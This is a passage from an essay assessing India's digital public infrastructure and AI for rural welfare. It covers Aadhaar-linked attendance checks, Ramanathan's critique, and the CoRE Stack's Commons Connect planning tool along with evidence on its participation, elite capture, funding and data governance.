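Supporters of India's approach point to its reach. Srinivasan, Sarma and Sharma report that Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 that India had built digital infrastructure for more than 1.4 billion people at very low cost, around "an open and accessible network". Supporters see such shared public systems as the alternative to the inequality Seth fears. They argue that if the state builds the identity and payment systems once, a poor farmer can use the same ones as a rich trader, and companies can't charge for entry.

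AI could widen that access further. Bhashini, the government's language programme, develops translation and speech tools for Indian languages so that people who can't read English, or can't read at all, can use public services. Seth welcomes tools like these for the same reason. The government's national AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, put people first among their principles but also favour innovation over restraint, and rely mainly on existing laws. Supporters can argue that delay also harms people, since a farmer who waits years for a perfect system gets no help in the meantime.

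The argument about leakage is also stronger than Seth allows. False attendance takes money from a fund meant for the poor. The government told the Parliament of India that Aadhaar authentication "reduces leakage and corruption" and that another payment route is available when it fails. Digital records also make some fraud visible. Nobody could have searched paper registers for 200,000 duplicate photographs. But the government's answer doesn't include how much money the checks have saved. Nobody can weigh the savings against the wages that genuine workers have lost unless both figures are known.

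Officials say people will stay in charge. Under the new scheme, AI will look for irregularities and trends but won't approve or reject projects automatically, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G* (2026). The new law also provides for compensation for late wages and stronger social audits, in which villagers check a scheme's records, according to the Government of Meghalaya's summary (2026). If officials honour these commitments, they will meet several of Seth's demands.

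### Ramanathan's critique

The lawyer Usha Ramanathan, a long-standing critic of Aadhaar, doubts that the promises were ever sincere. In *AI for Development*, an interview published before India's AI summit, Ramanathan (2026) says that business interests promoted Aadhaar in the name of the poor but wanted their data. She recalls that Nandan Nilekani, the project's chief spokesperson, spoke of a "trickle-up economy", in which people with little money would supply data that generates wealth. She thinks AI for development is being promoted in the same way. She and her fellow critics warned early on that manual workers and old people would have trouble proving their identity, and she says that every such warning has come true.

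Ramanathan and Seth agree about much of the harm, but she judges the motives more harshly. Seth thinks the pressures of profit and state control can lead well-meaning technologists astray, and he asks them to build something better. Ramanathan says the project was never as much about welfare as about corporate ambition. She argues that people have fought for centuries to run their own lives and would rather say of their errors, "let them be my own mistakes", so she questions why they would turn to AI at all.

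The most valuable part of the interview is her account of people who wake up afraid that their bank account won't work or that they won't get food that day. A count of failed transactions would not measure this fear, because someone whose fingerprint matched this morning may still worry about tomorrow. She is less convincing when she says there is "no feedback loop". The October upgrade, released after the interview, included offline attendance and exemptions, so officials do sometimes respond to failures. Because a government can build a harmful system with sincere intentions, her claim about motives is also hard to prove from the harm alone.

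### What a better model would leave undecided

If the attendance app recognised every face correctly, the man who lost three days' work would have been paid, and some of the fraud would stop. But a woman who dug her pits before the official hour could still lose the day's pay. The ministry would still decide how much fraud justifies stopping a wage payment, and a worker might still be unable to see why it had stopped hers. The promise that humans will make the final decision leaves open whether that means an official in Delhi or a village assembly that includes the worker.

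The government's defenders can reply that voters elect a government to make such choices, and that a national scheme can't have different rules in every village. Seth wants the people who depend on the scheme to help set its targets, see its data and challenge its decisions. Greater accuracy would make the app fairer under either arrangement, but it isn't a reason for India to choose one over the other.

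## What Seth wants built instead, and how it has fared

Seth wants communities to help design and run digital systems, governments to regulate them, and technologists to organise so they can change the companies that build them. Most of his own work has been on the first, so nearly all the evidence comes from villages. Local people there have learned to use machine learning in planning while still making the decisions themselves. Nobody has yet shown that the poorest villagers get more water or better land as a result.

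### Volunteers and stewards

Gram Vaani's volunteer clubs were the earlier model. Villagers in the clubs ran the service in their own area, recruiting callers and helping them record messages, but the central team kept control of the platform's moderation.

Gram Vaani also tried using AI to reduce the moderators' workload. Its 2021 study of AI-assisted moderation is now mostly of historical interest, because such tools depend on speech recognition, which has changed a lot since then.

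In the CoRE Stack, "landscape stewards" do a similar job. They are usually young people who already help their village deal with the panchayat. Non-profits train them to lead planning with Commons Connect, which is more technical than recruiting callers.

The project's name refers to "commoning". A commons is something people share, such as a pond, a grazing ground or a forest, and commoning is the work of looking after it together and agreeing who may use it. Commoning matters most to people with little land. In *Materialising Equity in Community-Centric AI Tools*, Ganapathy, Heeks and Iazzolino (2026) quote a villager in Rajasthan who explained that many families there own only three or four bighas (at most four acres), so most people rely on a shared well.

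### How Commons Connect works

The satellite maps behind Commons Connect also track how water, crops and tree cover have changed over the years. They show where a pond is, but not whether the families living beside it are allowed to use it.

A steward therefore goes from settlement to settlement and adds what people know, including which wells need repair, which households use each one, and those households' caste, income and livelihood. With both kinds of information on one map, villagers can compare settlements. A steward in Odisha gave an example in which the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the official categories for India's most disadvantaged groups, had two wells, while the Other Backward Classes, a broader category, had ten. People at the meeting then have to discuss how to make that more equal.

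Villagers next choose what to build and where. The app can help them compare sites, for example by estimating how well rain at each one would refill the groundwater. It turns their choices into a Detailed Project Report, which goes to a village meeting and then to the panchayat for approval. Getting approval can require following up villagers' demands with officials, which was the subject of CoRE Stack's monthly user meeting in January 2026.

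The project tries to keep machine learning in the background. Taru Jain, its design researcher, presented "More participation, less AI" at a symposium in Delhi in February 2026. The project had adopted the phrase from Ganapathy. CoRE Stack wrote afterwards that its teams rarely mention AI when they explain the app to villagers. This is slightly at odds with Seth's view that people need more awareness when they use AI, though villagers can dispute a map without knowing how it was made, provided someone tells them it may be wrong.

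Stewards seem to do this. Ganapathy and colleagues report that one trainer taught them to distrust an earlier mapping tool and test its results on the ground. A steward estimated that the app differed from actual conditions by 10–20%, and said that when it does, the group takes the villager's word.

A newer feature could weaken this habit. In March 2026 CoRE Stack introduced a "demand validator", which checks each proposed structure against rules about slope, catchment area and land use. It could save a village from digging a pond that will never fill. But a partner's staff member had told the Manchester researchers that a technical reason isn't enough to reject a demand, because the need matters more. If panchayat engineers start rejecting demands because they fail a test, the validator will give officials the kind of power over villagers that Seth warned about in his climate brief.

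### What the Manchester researchers found

Ganapathy and colleagues carried out the most detailed outside study of Commons Connect. They observed two pilots in Gujarat in April 2025, then held group discussions in Jharkhand, Rajasthan and Odisha that November. They spoke to 58 people: 25 villagers, 18 stewards, and 15 staff of the CommonsTech Foundation and its partners. The University of Manchester funded the research.

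Their most encouraging finding is that Commons Connect makes it easier for families from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes to take part. These families often live a few kilometres from the village centre and stay away from its meetings, which more powerful groups dominate. With Commons Connect, stewards hold discussions in each settlement, so the families can speak without making the journey or facing those groups. Some stewards also learned to prepare project reports, which experts used to prepare.

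The researchers found that the stewards needed a lot of help. A member of a partner's staff said the stewards could follow a fall in rainfall as a row of numbers but not as a graph. The app was available in Hindi, Gujarati and Kannada as well as English, but in November 2025 it still produced the final project report only in English. Ganapathy and colleagues worry that villagers could end up supplying data they can't use themselves, the same problem Seth had criticised in a public health project.

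They conclude that AI's contribution may be "more incremental than transformative". AI gives villagers more detailed evidence, but whether marginalised families attend the meeting and press their claims depends mostly on other things. This supports Seth's view that technology alone can't solve such problems. It also raises the question of how much of the benefit villagers would get from the same meetings with only a paper map.

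The study could not answer that question or show any effect on villagers' lives. It had no comparison villages, and the researchers did not count the works that officials approved or measure water or income. Villagers joined only three of the seven group discussions. The CommonsTech Foundation introduced Ganapathy to its partners, who organised her visits and, in Odisha, provided staff to translate. Ganapathy and colleagues acknowledge that they heard about the most marginalised people mainly through staff and stewards, and that stewards are more privileged than many of their neighbours. They say their findings are not conclusive evidence that the tool achieved equity.

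The study's criticisms are probably more reliable than its praise, because people with a stake in the project had little reason to invent problems with it. The praise is still useful as a description of how careful partners work. CoRE Stack's *On highways and backroads of AI, and Perspectives on Commons Connect* names three early partners behind the findings (the Foundation for Ecological Security, SUPPORT and Utthan) and credits their "wisdom and maturity", so less experienced organisations may not do as well.

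A stronger study would compare panchayats that use Commons Connect with similar ones that plan in the usual way, and count what each builds and for whom. The app already records the caste of households and the location of each demand, so the project has much of the data such a study would need.

### Nine thousand demands in Ramgarh

Systems that depend on local volunteers tend to spread slowly, since somebody has to find, train and support people in each new place. The best evidence that the CoRE Stack can overcome this problem comes from Ramgarh, a district of Jharkhand. CoRE Stack's *PRADAN’s Use of Commons Connect & Integration with Yuktadhara* (2026) reports that teams there, led by the large non-profit PRADAN, had collected 9,318 demands from about 237 villages by May. PRADAN then converted the demands into the format of Yuktadhara, the government's planning portal for the rural employment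 scheme.

The app appears to save time. CoRE Stack's *Front page coverage in Dainik Bhaskar!* summarises a newspaper report that village plans that used to take two weeks now take three or four days. Neither figure comes from a controlled comparison, but a saving is plausible because planners no longer have to gather maps from several places or copy out paper forms.

But the project grew in Ramgarh partly by changing who did the work. The District Collector, the senior official in the district, backed the effort. Teams of government employment assistants, junior engineers, staff of the state's rural livelihoods programme and panchayat workers spent about two days in each village. CoRE Stack says the teams consulted villagers before recording any demands. Even so, villagers may speak differently to a team of officials than to a steward who lives nearby, especially if they want to complain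 about the panchayat.

Most of the demands, 8,668, were also for individual households, and only 629, or about 7%, were for the community works that the word "commoning" suggests. Water and irrigation made up the largest group, at 3,309, including 1,143 for wells but only 49 for farm ponds and 18 for check dams. Shelters and other structures for livestock accounted for 3,192, and kitchen gardens for 2,397.

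These choices may be reasonable, since a goat shelter or a well can matter a great deal to a poor family, and NREGA's rules gave poorer groups priority for works on private land. But all the wells draw on the same groundwater, and open wells supply more than half of the district's irrigation. A village that asks mainly for private works could leave the work of replenishing that water to others. The Manchester researchers had heard in the pilots that planners usually favour private works over shared ones. In Ramgarh the app recorded this preference on a large scale but did not obviously change it.

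The 9,318 figure also counts requests, not completed ponds and shelters. The government replaced NREGA with a new scheme less than two months after the Ramgarh report. According to *Viksit Bharat* (2026), from the government's press office (PIB), panchayats choose and rank works through village meetings under the new Act, and officials then combine the plans at block, district and state level. Water works and livestock structures remain eligible. This gives Commons Connect an official process to feed into, but it doesn't guarantee money for any particular demand.

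### Local elites

A large landowner who dominates a planning meeting can present the outcome as the will of the village. Staff of the CommonsTech Foundation told Ganapathy and colleagues that they designed Commons Connect with this risk in mind. They said that village meetings don't happen in some places and that local elites capture them in others.

The project meets people by settlement and keeps a digital record of what they ask for. If a settlement asks for a well three years running and the panchayat instead builds three wells near its chairman's house, residents can point to the record. This is a real improvement on spoken requests that nobody wrote down, and it deals well with who gets heard. But the panchayat still decides what to approve, and officials will be embarrassed by the record only if they care what its readers think.

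Stewards could also become a small elite, because they know how to use the app, interpret its maps and draft the report, while most of their neighbours don't. The CoRE Stack could recruit them from more castes and classes, as Gram Vaani did with its volunteers. It could also publish each caste group's share of demands alongside its share of approvals, so that villagers and auditors could look into any large gap.

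### Who will pay

Training stewards and holding meetings costs money every year, and the people who benefit can't pay much. After the CoRE Stack missed the top ten in the AI for ALL challenge, Seth wrote to colleagues on 18 February 2026 that it had not "really demonstrated any business model so far". He noted that many competitors connected their data to insurance and other financial products. One successful entry gave farmers credit scores for loans, and another scored the disaster risk of individual buildings. He warned that competition to demonstrate scale was stiff and that the team could not "fall into a comfort zone".

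Seth hopes to attract funding for stewardship itself. FOSS United's *The CoRE stack open-source initiative* (2025), the outline of a talk to programmers, describes four layers of the project: maps, analysis, tools for communities, and links that carry a community's demands to public and private funders. The last layer is the least developed. Funders will want to see what their money achieved, but CoRE Stack still lists methods for measuring its impact as something it needs to build.

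Each likely source of money has a drawback. A company that pays for carbon or water credits may prefer the projects that are easiest to measure over the ones the village most wants. Lenders would pay for data about farms, but Seth has criticised digital loans that expose poor borrowers to distant companies. Philanthropy and corporate support leave villagers freer but can end at any time. CoRE Stack has announced one set of services with support from Tower Research Capital, a trading firm.

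Public money would fit Seth's argument best, since planning is part of a panchayat's job. The new employment Act raises the limit on administrative spending from 6% to 9% of the scheme's costs, and PIB says the increase will pay for training and field staff. States could use some of it to pay stewards. Stewards paid this way would depend on the government whose local officials they're supposed to challenge, so a village meeting should probably choose them and be able to remove them.

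### What governments should do

Seth wants governments to regulate digital public infrastructure for transparency and accountability because open code and privacy by design aren't enough, as he and his co-authors warned in their 2023 brief.

Seth's own project, the CoRE Stack, publishes its code and maps, but Commons Connect also collects the caste, income and livelihood of households. In July 2026, after teams in Ramgarh had collected thousands of demands, CoRE Stack was still discussing a draft on who owns the data from its fieldwork. Ganapathy and colleagues say that the issue didn't emerge as a central concern in their study but will need more attention as the project grows. The project sees itself as a partner of poor villages and may well handle the data responsibly, but a law would protect villagers if it didn't, or if another organisation took over the tools.

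Regulation would also make the record of demands more powerful if it required a panchayat to answer each demand by a fixed date and give reasons for any refusal, much as Seth has proposed for complaints about welfare benefits. Officials would object to the extra paperwork, which in Ramgarh would have meant more than 9,000 written answers. But the demands are already in a database, and a short reason from a standard list would usually be enough.

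Relying on governments has a weakness. In Seth's own account, states use technology for social control, so he is asking them to limit systems they often find useful. His demand isn't hopeless, because social movements won many of India's welfare rights, including the right to work under NREGA, by pressing governments for years. But this means regulation will depend on organised citizens, whom better technology can help but can't replace.

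### Technologists and their employers

Seth asks technologists to question what their work is for and to organise so that they can change what their employers build. A company can easily replace one engineer who refuses a project, but would find it much harder to replace several hundred. Collectives could also help with the divided responsibility Seth describes, by bringing together people who each see only a small part of a system.

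Protests by Google employees have had mixed results. In 2018 thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In 2024 employees held sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google fired dozens of them and kept the contract. Workers evidently have some leverage, but it depends on how much the company wants the contract and how easily it can replace the workers.

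Neither campaign addressed Seth's main concern. Engineers have organised against weapons and surveillance, where the harm is easy to see, but they have less reason to organise against a farming app that leaves poor farmers a little further behind each year. Many also own shares in their employer, so they gain from the profits Seth wants them to question.

Technologists can also help without confronting an employer. In November 2025 the CoRE Stack invited outsiders to build on its data, and students, ecologists and non-profit organisations took part. FOSS United is supporting three of the results, according to CoRE Stack. One is an economist's dashboard that relates changes in cropping in the Nashik district to commodity prices and market locations. Such contributions make the CoRE Stack more useful but do not change the large technology companies.
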